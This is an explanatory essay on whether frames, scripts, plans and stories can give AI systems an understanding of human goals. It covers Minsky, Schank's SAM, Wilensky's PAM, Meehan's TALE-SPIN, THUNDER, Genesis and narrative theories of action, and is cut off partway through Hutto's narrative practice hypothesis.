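# Whether stories and scripts can give AI systems an understanding of human goals

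## Frames, scripts, stories and what counts as understanding a goal

Story understanding is a branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to read a short narrative and answer questions about it, including questions whose answers are not in the text. It took shape in the 1970s, when several researchers concluded that a machine could follow what people do, and why, only if it already had extensive knowledge of ordinary life. They proposed storing that knowledge in structures that represent typical scenes, routine sequences of events, and stories about characters who want things. Researchers still disagree about whether such structures can give a machine an understanding of human goals. The debate now also concerns language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, and it matters to anyone trying to build AI systems whose aims people would endorse.

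### A burnt hamburger

In one of the field's stock examples, a customer called John goes to a restaurant and orders a hot dog. The waiter has none, so John asks for a hamburger. It comes burnt, and he leaves.

Anyone who reads this story knows that John did not eat the hamburger, did not pay for it and was annoyed, although the text states none of these facts. *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the story with the answers given by SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), a program that Roger Schank's group built at Yale University. SAM's answers included all three facts, and also that John was angry because the meat was overcooked and left without paying because he was angry. The program printed "Probably" when asked whether John had sat down.

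That "probably" belongs in some of the other answers too. Most people would guess that John left without paying, but some customers pay for bad food and never go back. If the story went on to mention a banknote on the table, a reader would drop the conclusion that he didn't pay but still think he was annoyed. Much of what readers add to a story is an assumption they hold until something in the text counts against it.

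The philosopher John Searle used an easier version of the example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). In his version, the man storms out angrily without paying or tipping, and the reader has to infer only that he didn't eat the hamburger. In the SAM version, the reader must infer the motive as well as the missing events.

### Frames

*A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) proposed how a machine might hold such knowledge, and many later researchers took up the proposal. Minsky thought that most theories of thinking used pieces that were too small. In his view, people understand a living room or a party by recalling a large structure from memory and adjusting it to fit what is in front of them, rather than by putting together separate facts.

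Minsky defined a frame as a data structure for representing a typical situation. Its top levels are fixed and hold whatever is always true of the situation. Below them are slots, which he called terminals, that hold the details of the particular case. A slot can restrict what fills it, for instance to a person or an object of sufficient value. Most slots start with a default that a better-fitting fact can easily replace. The frame also includes information about how to use it, what to expect next and what to do if that doesn't happen.

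Minsky's fullest example is a child's birthday party. A dictionary might define it as a party to celebrate a birthday, which omits nearly everything an American child of the time knew about one. His frame has slots for dress (Sunday best), games (hide and seek, pin the tail on the donkey), decorations, a meal, and a cake with candles to blow out and a wish to make. Another slot is for the present, which the guest must buy and wrap and which must please the host. This slot has no default, so the guest has to think about it. Minsky suggested that the slots of a frame may be the questions a situation usually raises, such as what to give, whether the host will like it, and where to find the money.

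He tried the idea on a story from Eugene Charniak's 1972 thesis on children's stories. Jane is invited to Jack's party and wonders whether he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, and it makes no sound. Young readers understand that she wants to buy the kite as a present but has no money, although the story never uses the words "present" and "money". Her wondering matches a question already in the party frame, and the silent bank matches another. The frame includes a goal only as a condition on a slot, which is that the present must please Jack.

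Minsky described several ways a system could respond when an important condition of a frame fails. It can search memory for another frame that would keep as many of the filled slots as possible. It can find an excuse for the misfit, as when a chair that is much too small turns out to be a toy. It can follow advice stored with the frame for that sort of trouble, or give up the frame and pass on a summary of what went wrong. John's hamburger calls for an excuse because the food slot is filled by something unfit to eat. A reader keeps the restaurant frame and explains the missing meal by the state of the meat.

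Minsky apologised in the memo for describing structures without the processes that would use them. He also said that the basic idea was not original, since it was in the tradition of the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's "schema". Psychologists still use "schema" as their general word for organised knowledge of a kind of thing or event.

### Scripts

In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank remarked that researchers who accepted Minsky's approach might not agree on what it meant, then asked, "What is a frame anyway?" His own, narrower version was the script, a frame for a routine sequence of events. He defined a script as a predetermined causal chain in which each action produces the conditions that allow the next. A script takes the point of view of one participant, so a cook's restaurant script differs from a customer's. Schank's customer script begins with the reason for the whole sequence,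 which is to get food and so become less hungry and more content.

In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, the psychologists Bower, Black and Turner (1979) printed a fuller restaurant script, adapted from a 1977 book by Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson. They then tested whether people have anything like it in memory.

| Part | Content of the restaurant script |
|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waiter or waitress, cook, cashier, owner |
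| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
| Scene 1: entering | The customer comes in, looks for a table, chooses a place and sits down |
| Scene 2: ordering | The customer reads the menu, decides, signals the waitress and orders; she takes the order to the cook, who prepares the food |
| Scene 3: eating | The cook gives the food to the waitress, she brings it to the table, and the customer eats it |
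| Scene 4: exiting | The waitress writes the bill and brings it over; the customer tips her, pays the cashier and leaves |
| Results | The customer has less money and is no longer hungry; the owner has more money |

Schank pointed to a small sign in ordinary English that people rely on such structures. After mentioning a restaurant, a writer can refer to "the waitress" without introducing her. The word "restaurant" is not enough by itself, however, since readers don't expect menus and tips when a lorry delivers fuel oil to one. The sequence can also branch, because customers fetch their own food in a cafeteria and may pay at the table elsewhere. Schank considered eating and paying the crucial parts, where the branches rejoin.

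John's visit runs normally as far as the third scene and breaks off just before he eats. Both crucial events are missing, and none of the listed results occurs: John is still hungry, he still has his money, and the owner is no richer. The script doesn't include anger or walking out. To infer those, a reader has to understand that John came to eat, that the burnt meat has defeated his purpose, and that payment is normally for a meal. Schank handled a related case, in which a customer finds his hamburger tasteless and wants the waitress to shout at the chef, by attaching a separate script for complaining.

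The reason at the head of Schank's script is a goal, a state of affairs that a person is trying to bring about or keep. A plan is a set of actions chosen because they are expected to achieve a goal. Schank used the example of a hungry bear to distinguish plans from scripts. A bear that has always lived in the same forest, where the bees have always let it take their honey, can follow a script by repeating what it did before. A bear new to the woods knows only what it likes to eat, so it needs a plan. *Language and Memory* (Schank, 1980) states that goals give rise to plans, and plans give rise to scripts. Schank and Abelson placed themes above goals. Themes are the roles, relationships and life aims from which an observer can predict what a person will want.

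### Narratives

A script describes restaurant visits in general, whereas a narrative describes a particular person's visit. Here, "narrative" and "story" both mean an account of what particular agents do, what happens to them, and how one event leads to another, in a world whose workings the audience largely takes for granted.

Minsky supposed that listeners also have frames for stories, with slots for the setting, the protagonists, the main event and the moral. His example was a fable about a wolf and a lamb. Its opening supplies two antagonists, a river and a motive for the wolf, and the word "excuse" leads the listener to expect the wolf to lie. Listeners also infer details from the setting. Because the lamb is drinking beside a river, they assume it is drinking water, even if they usually drink wine themselves.

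Order matters as much as setting. If John left before the hamburger came, the fact that it was burnt would not explain his behavior. Most stories also include a departure from routine, which a script lacks. When Bower and colleagues asked students for a completely common, boring story about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, the students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures or describe the frustration of a long wait, so the psychologists had to ask for a list of actions instead.

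### Four things that "understanding a goal" can mean

People who disagree over whether a machine understands human goals often have different abilities in mind.

The least demanding way to show understanding of a goal is to answer questions about a familiar routine. Anyone who knows the restaurant routine can say that John went to the restaurant to eat, without thinking about John himself, because the goal is part of the routine.

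Readers need more than a script to infer the unstated goal behind an unfamiliar action. Schank's example was a man who wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and decides to get some arsenic. The text gives his ambition, but the reader has to infer his nearer goal of getting rid of whoever stands in the way. Schank thought it unreasonable to suppose that people have a script for wanting to be a supervisor, and he noted that the passage would be about as easy to follow if the man wanted to be king or president of the men's club. *Understanding Connected Text* gives a simpler example, in which a hungry man takes out the Yellow Pages, presumably to find a restaurant. If he takes out *Popular Mechanics* instead, most readers can't tell why, and the slides mark that line with a question mark.

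Another ability is foreseeing the consequences that a person would care about. In the kite story, a friend warns Jane that Jack already has a kite and will make her take the new one back. Buying a kite has many other consequences, such as leaving the shop with one fewer, but the friend picks out the one that matters to Jane. Minsky added that Jack might not mind owning two kites, but probably realises that he will get only one present from her and would prefer something different. To predict Jack's reaction, the friend also has to know something about what he wants.

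Understanding a goal is different from acting to serve it. A person can answer questions about routines, infer hidden goals and foresee consequences without using that knowledge to help anyone. In one story in the slides, a man carries a gun into a liquor store and demands money, and the owner hands it over because he does not want to get hurt. The robber understands the owner's goal, and the robbery depends on his correctly predicting what the owner will do to stay unharmed. A system can also serve a goal without understanding it, as a thermostat does when it keeps a family warm.

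### Why the question bears on value alignment

Value alignment means making an AI system pursue only aims that are good for people or that they endorse. One obstacle is that people cannot list everything they want. When John ordered a hamburger, he did not add that it should not be burnt, that it should arrive the same evening, or that the cook should not take it from another customer's plate. A longer order would not have helped much, because he could never have listed every such condition.

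In *Plans*, Schank and Abelson describe a similar difficulty with knowledge of situations. A programmer could write a script for being stopped by the police for speeding, but nobody could write one for every possible story, so they concluded that a system for understanding stories would need more general means of planning. In value alignment, the gap is between what people ask for and what they would accept. Scripts and stories might fill it because they contain so much that people leave unsaid. A designer who relied on them would still need to know which of the four abilities they provide, because a system could answer every question about restaurants correctly and still serve burnt food.

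Researchers hold five positions on this question. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, proposed that a machine can understand what people do by using explicit structures, namely scripts for routine situations and plans for new ones. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people themselves make sense of one another through stories, and learn from them what it is to act for a reason. Another group wants to use stories to teach machines human values, arguing that storytellers show which conduct their culture approves of and which it condemns. Advocates of inverse planning would model a person as a planner and infer the person's goal by working out which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Searle and those who agree with him deny that stored structures amount to understanding, because a program can manipulate the symbols for restaurants and hamburgers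 without knowing what they mean.

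## The case for explicit scripts, plans and goals

To test Schank and Abelson's claim about what a program would need to know, Schank's group at Yale wrote several programs from the mid-1970s onward. The programs handled only a small number of short stories, but they show in detail how a machine might get from a sentence to a goal, and their mistakes show what people had to supply first.

### Acts and causes

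Schank came to stories from machine translation. People translate easily from one language to another, he reasoned, so they must have a way of representing meaning that doesn't depend on either language. His notation for this meaning, conceptual dependency, replaces ordinary verbs with a small set of primitive acts; Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.2*, lists eleven. PTRANS stands for a change of place, ATRANS for a change in an abstract relationship such as ownership, MTRANS for passing on information, MBUILD for forming a thought, and INGEST for taking something into the body. "Give", "take", "buy" and "sell" all involve a transfer, so a program can use one set of rules about what happens when something changes hands.

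The notation also exposes what a sentence leaves unsaid. "I like books" mentions no action, so a program that needs one to complete the representation adds the act of reading. In a harder example from Schank, one person offers another a piece of chocolate, and the other replies, "I just had an ice cream cone." To understand this as a refusal, a program must infer that receiving the chocolate would let the person eat it, that eating it would satisfy them, and that the ice cream has already met that goal.

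Such reasoning depends on links between events. Schank identified four, and all of them occur in John's visit to the restaurant.

| Link | What it connects | Example from John's visit |
|---|---|---|
| Result | An act to the state it produces | The cook leaves the meat on too long, and it burns |
| Enable | A state to an act it makes possible | John has food in front of him, so he could eat |
| Initiate | An event or state to the thought it sets off | The burnt meat makes John decide to leave |
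| Reason | A thought to the act it leads to | Having decided to leave, he goes |

Schank added the rule that acts can result only in states, and only states can enable acts. A chain of physical events therefore alternates between the two, and a program has to find every missing step. Schank admitted that this made the chains precise but very cumbersome. The steps can be broken down without limit, since going to a restaurant requires walking, and walking requires putting one foot in front of the other. How much detail to include depends on what the reader wants to know.

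He also used the chains to measure how much an event matters to a story. An event with many causal connections is important, while one without consequences can be forgotten. The burnt hamburger explains why John got angry and why he left, but a remark about the wallpaper would probably explain neither.

### From chains to themes

A program can't build every causal chain from individual links. Walking into a restaurant doesn't by itself imply ordering or paying, and storytellers leave out the intermediate steps because they expect the audience to know them. Schank concluded that people remember the connection from earlier visits. He therefore called scripts prepackaged sequences of causal chains, because someone has already worked out the links and the program retrieves them together.

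James Meehan, one of Schank's students, later described scripts as what remains of a plan once it has become routine and most of the planning logic has gone (his recollections appear in *The Story of Meehan's Tale-Spin*, Wardrip-Fruin, 2006). A diner, for example, no longer has to think about how to get food from a stranger. But a script includes little to explain why someone would depart from it.

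Schank and Abelson looked for explanations of that kind in the plans, goals and themes above the script. A program can use a character's theme to look for what else the character is likely to want. It can use a goal to look for what might conflict with it and when the character would give it up. The choice of plan may reveal something about the character, and it suggests what the character will try next if the plan fails.

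Suppose John is a restaurant inspector. He follows the same script as any other customer, but his theme is now his job, and his goal is to find out how well the kitchen works. The burnt hamburger doesn't defeat that goal and may be what he came to discover, and he might well pay and keep the receipt. A program with only the restaurant script would get this story wrong.

### John's hamburger in SAM

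SAM, the script-applying program, worked mainly at the lowest of these levels. A version from the mid-1970s had three regular scripts, for taking a bus, taking the subway and eating in a restaurant. It also had smaller structures for unusual events such as falling ill or having one's pocket picked. The restaurant script, the largest, took up about 64,000 characters. SAM processes John's story roughly as follows.

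SAM first has to choose a script. A parser turns "John went to a restaurant" into a PTRANS in which John moves himself inside a restaurant. This matches a pattern in the restaurant script that has blanks for the person and the place. The pattern doesn't specify how he travelled or where he came from, so "John walked into Leone's" would also match. SAM then brings the script into memory and uses it to predict what comes next.

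A program can badly misread a story if it chooses the wrong script. *Understanding Connected Text* gives an example from FRUMP, a program that summarised news stories. After reading a headline about the Pope's death shaking the western hemisphere, FRUMP reported that the Pope had died and that there had been an earthquake.

The next step is to bind the roles by deciding who or what in the story fills each slot. John becomes the customer, and the hot dog becomes the food. Each role accepts only certain kinds of things, so SAM could distinguish a waiter bringing a hamburger from a waiter bringing the bill. When a story left a role unfilled, SAM used a default, such as "meal" for unnamed food.

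SAM then fills in events that the story omits. The text jumps from John's arrival to his order, so SAM follows the script's default path, in which John looks around, sees a free table, walks over to it and sits down. The program adds these events to its record and links them by cause and time. "Probably" was a reasonable answer to the question about sitting down because the event came from the script, not the text.

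SAM's scripts included interferences, which block the normal course of events, and resolutions, which get it going again. When the waiter has no hot dogs, the customer can resolve the interference by asking for a hamburger. A burnt hamburger is more serious because it defeats the purpose of the visit. The script also treated the visit as a bargain in which the customer gets food and owes money for it. After an order, SAM therefore predicted that the story would mention preparing, serving, eating or paying, but not the customer leaving. If the customer did leave at that stage, the program could follow an abort path, which ended the script early.

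SAM can answer whether John paid by checking the chain of events it has built. The chain contains a burnt hamburger, an angry customer and a departure, but no payment. SAM's answer gave the first three as the reason he didn't pay.

This success is less impressive because John's anger probably came from SAM's script. The usual published outline of the restaurant script contains no angry customers, but SAM's working version did. In another of its stories, John sits down in a restaurant, gets mad and leaves. SAM's paraphrase added that no waiter had come to his table, because its script already included a customer who gets irritated when nobody takes his order. If John's anger in the earlier story also came from a stored path in the script, the program retrieved his motive without working it out from what he wanted.

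A longer story is better evidence for the theory. John takes a bus to New York and then the subway to Leone's, and on the subway a thief picks his pocket. He eats lasagne, finds that he can't pay, and has to wash dishes. Having money is a condition of the restaurant script, so SAM searched for a reason it no longer held and found the theft. This connected an event on the subway to a problem in the restaurant, which a program handling each script separately could not have done. SAM took about eight minutes to turn the story's nine sentences into a record of 56 main events and 39 supporting conditions and inferences.

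SAM could follow only one main character, and it had no good way to represent two people doing different things at the same time. It also depended on the story following a routine that someone had already described.

### Stories without a script

Robert Wilensky's 1978 program PAM (Plan Applier Mechanism) addressed the last of these limits by looking for a plan that would explain a character's action, and a goal that would explain the plan. The liquor-store robbery from the previous section shows what this adds.

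At the start of the story, John wants money. He then gets a gun. The gun doesn't make him richer by itself, but it makes a threat credible. Threatening people is one way to make them hand things over, and a liquor store has both cash and someone to threaten. John's actions make sense together if he is planning a robbery. So does his remark to the owner that he wants some money, which would be odd but harmless from an unarmed customer.

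*Understanding Connected Text* includes output from PAM that adds a threat the story never mentions. In PAM's retelling from John's point of view, John said he would shoot the shopkeeper unless he got the money. PAM's explanation for why John left was that he didn't want to get caught. The story never states that goal, which John has only because of the plan he chose.

Wilensky thought everyday planning was difficult because people often want several things at once. Buying nails or a hammer is easy, but it takes skill to notice that one trip will do for both. In *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations*, Wilensky (1981) proposed treating such problems as goals in their own right, which he called meta-goals. A person whose goals conflict acquires a meta-goal of resolving the conflict, and the ways of resolving it are ordinary plans.

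Wilensky's main example was a man who wants his newspaper but sees that it is raining. He also wants to stay dry, so the usual plan of walking outside no longer suits him. He can put on a raincoat, which is a standard solution to this conflict. If he can't find it, he can send the dog. He can also ask why he wanted the paper, decide that he wanted the news, and turn on the radio. When no alternative plan works, changing the circumstances may help. In another of Wilensky's examples, a man wants to live in San Francisco and also near Mary, who lives in New York, so he tries to persuade her to move.

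Some conflicts between goals have no solution, and the person must give something up. In Wilensky's model, the planner imagines the possible outcomes, estimates the value of each, and chooses the best. The options include satisfying a goal only partly, as when someone runs through the rain to get less wet. A reader can use the same model in reverse. If John lets himself get soaked to fetch his newspaper, the reader can conclude that he values the newspaper more than staying dry.

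Here a story is evidence of what a person values, as well as what the person is trying to do. But the inference relies on the strong assumptions that John noticed the rain and considered the alternatives. Wilensky also assumed that a planner could compare the values of all goals on one scale, and he acknowledged that he had not solved how to assign those values. He was adding knowledge about conflicts to a new version of PAM in 1981, so the robbery answers don't show how well this part worked.

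Wilensky wanted programs to use the same knowledge for planning and for understanding. Someone who wants to keep fit may take up jogging, and someone who sees a new jogger can guess the reason. If the knowledge is good enough for both purposes, a program should also be able to generate a story from some characters and their goals.

### Testing the theory by making stories

Meehan's program TALE-SPIN gave animal characters problems such as hunger, then simulated their attempts to solve them. *The Metanovel* (Meehan, 1976) describes the knowledge the program needed, which covered the physical world, social relationships, bodily needs, ways of getting objects and information, and how plans and goals fit together.

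Characters acted by following procedures for achieving particular states, including getting close to something, finding something out and gaining control of an object. Each procedure offered several methods with conditions attached. To get near someone, a character could go to them, persuade them to come, arrange a meeting place or have a third party bring them together. Persuasion included asking, giving reasons, bargaining and making threats. The choice among these depended on the characters' relationship, so a character wouldn't threaten someone it liked a lot.

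In one complete story, Joe Bear is hungry and asks Irving Bird where to find honey. Irving refuses to tell him. Joe offers to bring him a worm in return, and Irving agrees and tells him where to find one. Joe fetches the worm, but Irving breaks his promise, so Joe threatens to hit him. Irving then tells him where the honey is, the bee who owns it lets Joe have it, and Joe eats. The user decided whether Irving would agree, keep his promise and give in to the threat. The program worked out Joe's moves, each of which served his original goal of getting something to eat.

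One small change in the user's choices sent an earlier version of the program into an endless loop. In the story, which Wardrip-Fruin reproduces from Meehan's thesis, Irving again agrees to trade the honey's location for a worm, but this time he refuses to say where a worm is. Joe offers him a worm for that information. Joe still needs to find a worm, so he asks Irving where one is. Irving refuses, and Joe makes the same offer again. The program looped because it kept no record of goals that had already failed. Meehan added this record, including the reason for each failure, so a character could recognize that it had already tried an approach without success.

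Another of these "mis-spun tales", as Meehan called them, concerns Henry Ant, who goes to the river where his good friend Bill Bird is sitting, slips, falls in and drowns. Bill doesn't save him because in that version a character learned of another's presence only if the other spoke, and Henry can't call for help. Meehan added a rule that characters notice when someone arrives nearby, and Bill then saved his friend. But the program represented gravity as a character that grabbed Henry and pulled them both into the water. In a later run gravity drowned, because it had no friend to rescue it. Meehan solved this by having gravity push Henry instead.

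A human writer could have left out all this knowledge without noticing, because readers supply it themselves, as when they assume that Bill can see his friend. A simulation can't rely on readers for this, so a missing rule tends to cause errors in the story. These errors support Schank and Abelson's position in one respect, since Meehan could trace each one to a specific gap and repair it. They also suggest that there may be many such gaps, even in a world with a few talking animals and a river.

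TALE-SPIN went further than PAM's robbery story in representing what characters believe. In another story, Arthur Bear asks George Bird where to find honey. George works out what Arthur would believe if George answered, and predicts that Arthur would plan to eat the honey. According to Meehan, George then looks for a consequence that would make George himself happy or sad. He finds none, and the program consults the user and then has George lie. Arthur goes to the place George described, finds no one there, concludes that George lied and trusts him less from then on.

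George can therefore foresee what another character will want to do, but he considers only the effects on himself. Arthur's hunger doesn't matter to him unless the program contains a rule linking it to George's own happiness.

Stories are also difficult to use as a record of how people pursue goals because they reflect the author's goals as well as the characters'. Dehn, in *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN*, argued that writers usually decide on an event first and then invent reasons for it, rather than beginning with a world and seeing what happens in it. In her example from *The Empire Strikes Back*, a viewer would say that Leia and Han Solo visit an old friend of Solo's because they need somewhere to hide. Dehn thought the writers had invented the friend to get Solo out of the way for a while, so that Luke Skywalker could take the credit for some heroism. A program that learned about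 people from stories would have to separate the characters' desire for things to go well from the author's desire for a good story.

### Whether a plan is right

Planning procedures determine whether an action is likely to achieve a goal, but not whether anyone should take it. A later story generator, based on a new version of TALE-SPIN, illustrates the problem. A reader commenting on Wardrip-Fruin recounted a story he had heard from the system's developer, Michael Cox, in which police officers enter a family's house to find hidden drugs. The officers have a plan for getting information by beating people. The plan doesn't require them to believe that a person has the information, so they beat every member of the family, none of whom knows anything.

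A programmer could prevent this by adding the missing condition, so that the police would beat only the people who they thought knew where the drugs were. Their plan would work better, but it would still be wrong, and nothing in the system would represent that.

John Reeves built a program called THUNDER to judge both whether a plan will work and whether it is right. He treated these as separate questions in *Computational Morality* (1991), his dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles. In one of his stories, two men on a hunting trip catch a rabbit, tie a stick of dynamite to it for fun, light the fuse and let it go. The rabbit runs for cover under their truck.

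The men made a practical mistake by not considering where a frightened rabbit would run. Readers also tend to feel that the men deserve to lose the truck, which a goal-based account can't explain. If the rabbit had run the other way, the plan would have succeeded and the men would have had their fun. THUNDER contained moral beliefs of its own, including ones that condemned this sort of cruelty. It could compare them with what the characters evidently thought acceptable, and the conflict between the two was the point of the story.

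This distinction matters for value alignment because a system that only recognises goals would treat the hunters' fun as one more thing to help with. However, Reeves supplied THUNDER's moral beliefs, so the program showed how a machine could apply such beliefs to a story but not where it should get them.

### Schank's revision

By 1980 Schank no longer thought that people stored scripts as complete sequences. Psychologists had found that readers confused stories about visiting a dentist with stories about visiting a doctor, which would be surprising if each kind of visit had its own script. Schank concluded that people had no dentist script.

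In *Language and Memory*, Schank proposed that people build the sequence when they need it, from smaller pieces that many situations share. He called these pieces memory organization packets, or MOPs. A visit to the doctor draws on at least five, including one for professional office visits, one for contracts and one for fixing a problem. The office-visit packet supplies the waiting room, which is much the same at a lawyer's office. The contract packet supplies the bill and the knowledge that a doctor can sue a patient who doesn't pay. Knowledge of doctors supplies only the medical part of the visit.

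This arrangement avoids storing the same fact in many places and makes knowledge easier to transfer. John's unpaid bill is an example. SAM's restaurant script had to include paths for customers who leave early. With a general packet for contracts, a program might work out that people don't expect to pay for something unusable, and apply the same idea to a burnt hamburger, a ruined shirt or a bad haircut. Schank didn't discuss John's case, but he wanted the packets to support this kind of generalisation.

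Packets also help with inputs that have no script. Someone who hears "My drain pipe is overflowing" might reply that they know a good plumber, that it will cost a lot, or that the speaker should try a drain cleaner. Several Yale researchers had explained such replies with a plumber script. Schank thought a packet for fixing problems was more plausible. It has places for finding someone to help, persuading them, and reaching a solution, so each reply addresses some part of the speaker's likely goal.

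The new theory also drew on individual experiences. Schank knew a restaurant in Boston, Legal Seafood, where customers paid before they ate. Anyone who had been there would remember it on entering another restaurant with the same rule, and could use that one visit to predict what would happen next. He defined understanding as finding the closest earlier experience and using the expectations that come with it.

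The revised theory is more flexible than the original, but it requires a program to do much more. SAM matched a sentence to a pattern and retrieved a finished sequence. A system using MOPs has to find several relevant packets, fit their parts together in the right order and decide which details of an old experience apply to the new one. Schank called that last decision one of the hardest in understanding an event, and he left open how people learn to make it.

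### Winston and Genesis

Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave stories a larger role. In *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis* (2011), he argued that the ability to tell, understand and recombine stories separates human intelligence from that of other primates. If he was right, story understanding is central to building an intelligent machine, and a program that answers questions about restaurants does only a small part of what is needed.

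His group's system, Genesis, read short summaries in simple English, including one of *Macbeth*. It used two kinds of knowledge. The first was common-sense rules, which added events and causes that the text omitted, for instance that someone who has been killed is dead. Some rules gave only possible explanations, such as that a person may kill someone who has angered them, and Genesis used these when it had no better explanation for an event. The second was patterns for larger ideas. In a simplified pattern for revenge, one person harms another, and that harm leads the second person to harm the first. Genesis could search its network of causes for this pattern and find revenge in *Macbeth* even though the summary never used the word.

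Genesis's interpretation of a story depended on the rules it was given. Winston's group gave it a summary of the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, along with rules for readers sympathetic to one side or the other. Genesis interpreted the same events as unjustified retaliation for a reader on Estonia's side and as teaching a lesson for one on Russia's. This ability is useful for a system that has to understand people who disagree. Like THUNDER, though, Genesis had no way to decide which view to adopt.

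Genesis's hand-written rules limited the stories it could handle. Bryan Williams, Henry Lieberman and Winston tried to reduce this problem in *Understanding Stories with Large-Scale Common Sense* (2017) by connecting Genesis to ConceptNet, a large network of everyday facts, many contributed by volunteers. Their extension, Aspire, used tens of thousands of ConceptNet's statements about goals to infer what characters wanted and how that explained their actions. For example, the fact that hungry people want to eat can connect a character's hunger to a later trip to the kitchen, even if nobody has written a Genesis rule for that connection.

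ConceptNet's statements are less precise than hand-written rules, and many are true only some of the time, so the group used them for breadth and kept Genesis's rules for exact reasoning. In a small study, people judged the system's answers to questions about stories to be plausible. This is encouraging, but a plausible goal may not be the character's actual goal. For example, a man who goes to the kitchen may well be hungry, but he may be looking for his keys.

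### Visible reasoning, written by hand

Searle and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that programs like these understand anything. Even if they are right, there is a strong practical argument for Schank and Abelson's position. These systems store each goal as an explicit item in a data structure, and people can read the steps leading to it, so they can check whether the machine has misunderstood a person's aims. If PAM infers that John means to rob a store, a programmer can find the plan that connects the gun to the money. If the inference is wrong, the programmer can identify the faulty step and change it, as Meehan did when he made Bill Bird notice his friend.

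Visible rules are a limited safeguard because people can't foresee every way the rules will combine. Although Meehan said he enjoyed adding rules to TALE-SPIN because he couldn't predict exactly what would happen, he could find the cause afterwards.

The drawback is that someone has to provide the knowledge. Wilensky thought that planning for a single everyday goal was fairly simple and mainly a matter of applying a rather large amount of knowledge about the world. SAM needed about 64,000 characters to describe eating in a restaurant, and that version left out fast-food and expensive restaurants. For the Yale programs, a few graduate students had to think of everything in advance, even that a bird can see an ant fall into a river. ConceptNet spread the work over many volunteers, and other researchers have tried to have programs learn scripts from text.

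## The case that people make sense of one another through stories

Children learn to explain why John walked out of the restaurant without anyone programming a restaurant script into them. Several philosophers and psychologists think they learn this from stories. Some also hold that a reason for acting makes sense only as part of a story.

### Two modes of thought

Jerome Bruner gave this view its best-known form in psychology in *Actual Minds, Possible Worlds* (1986), where he distinguished two ways of ordering experience. In the logical, or paradigmatic, mode, people look for general categories and causes and test their conclusions for truth. In the narrative mode, they think about people's intentions and what comes of those intentions in a particular time and place, and a good story convinces them by being lifelike. Bruner held that neither mode can be reduced to the other.

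Someone thinking about John in the logical mode might say that customers who get inedible food usually leave without paying. In the narrative mode, they would recount his disappointments in sequence to show why this customer had had enough.

Bruner's distinction does not settle whether explaining an action requires a story. A generalisation about customers and a few facts about John might explain his departure just as well. An argument that the story is necessary has to identify what an action lacks without one.

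### MacIntyre on intelligible action

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre asks what a man in a garden is doing. "Digging", "taking exercise", "preparing for winter" and "pleasing his wife" may all be correct answers, but an observer doesn't understand the man until they know which intention is primary. MacIntyre's test is to ask what the man would do if things were different, such as whether he would keep digging if he found out that it no longer pleased his wife. If he would, the digging belongs to the yearly upkeep of a house and garden; otherwise, it belongs to the history of a marriage. A neighbour who offered to finish the digging would be useful in the first case but might defeat his purpose in the second.

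In another of MacIntyre's examples, a young man at a bus stop turns to a stranger and tells him the Latin name of the common wild duck. The sentence is clear, but the stranger has no idea what the man is doing. Any of several stories would explain it. The man may have mistaken the stranger for someone who asked him about ducks in the library yesterday. His psychotherapist may have told him to overcome his shyness by talking to people, or he may be a spy giving a badly chosen password.

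MacIntyre argues that knowing the man's purpose may not be enough for the stranger to understand him, because a purpose can be as baffling as an action. For example, the man might explain that he was answering a question, but agree that the stranger never asked one. The stranger would then know the man's stated purpose and still not understand him.

MacIntyre's remarks on recipes apply directly to scripts. Breaking six eggs into a bowl and adding flour makes sense as part of a recipe. If a lecturer did this in the middle of a talk on Kant's ethics, he would be following a familiar sequence correctly, but his audience would still be bewildered. A program that recognised that he was making a cake would not have explained why he was doing it during the talk.

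These examples are good evidence that actions need a context, but weaker evidence that the context must be a narrative. The library explanation consists of an earlier conversation, a mistaken belief and a wish to be helpful, and a program like Wilensky's could store all three. MacIntyre could answer that anyone who puts them in order and connects them has written a short history. But a definition that broad would also make PAM's account of the liquor-store robbery a narrative.

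MacIntyre made a stronger claim, that people live stories before anyone tells them. *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding* (JAGL, 2020) reproduces his replies to two opponents. The philosopher Louis Mink had argued that life has no beginnings or endings, and that only someone looking back can call a hope unfulfilled or a parting final. MacIntyre answered that people look back in this way during their lives as well as in books, and that death is an ending. The narrator of Jean-Paul Sartre's novel *La Nausée* claims that storytellers impose order on actions that had none. In reply, MacIntyre tried to imagine actions without any narrative order. The closest he came was a page of Samuel Johnson's travel notes, and even these read to him like pieces of a broken-up story.

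This is a fair reply to the claim that actions have no order of their own, but it doesn't show that a life has one correct story. MacIntyre thought a life could have one. He judged that the life of Thomas Becket, the murdered archbishop, was really a tragedy, though medieval writers had told it as a saint's life and as a saga. MacIntyre gives little argument in the extract for preferring the tragedy.

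MacIntyre also wrote that without stories, children would grow up as "unscripted, anxious stutterers in their actions as in their words". He presented no evidence for this, but psychologists could test it more easily than the rest of his view.

### Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis

*The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, by Daniel Hutto, develops a more precise version of the claim about childhood. He thinks people rely on folk psychology, by which he means the everyday practice of explaining actions by reasons, less than most philosophers suppose. In shops and restaurants, established roles and rules usually tell everyone what to do, and people look for reasons mainly when somebody departs from the routine. On this account, people follow scripts in routine situations and use stories to explain departures from them. For example, the waiter doesn't need to consider what John believes until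 John unexpectedly gets up to leave.

Hutto's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain an action by a reason, a person must attribute at least a belief and a desire that fit together. A man eats yoghurt for breakfast because he wants to be healthy and believes that yoghurt will make him so.
2. Children learn about desires and beliefs separately. At about two, they know that different people want different things. Later they pass the false-belief test, in which they say where a puppet called Maxi thinks some biscuits are after someone has moved them in his absence.
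3. A child can have both concepts without knowing how beliefs and desires combine into reasons. Hutto cites research in which five-year-olds failed to use a simple understanding of false belief to work out people's perspectives.
4. Children also have to learn how a person's character, history and circumstances affect what they do.
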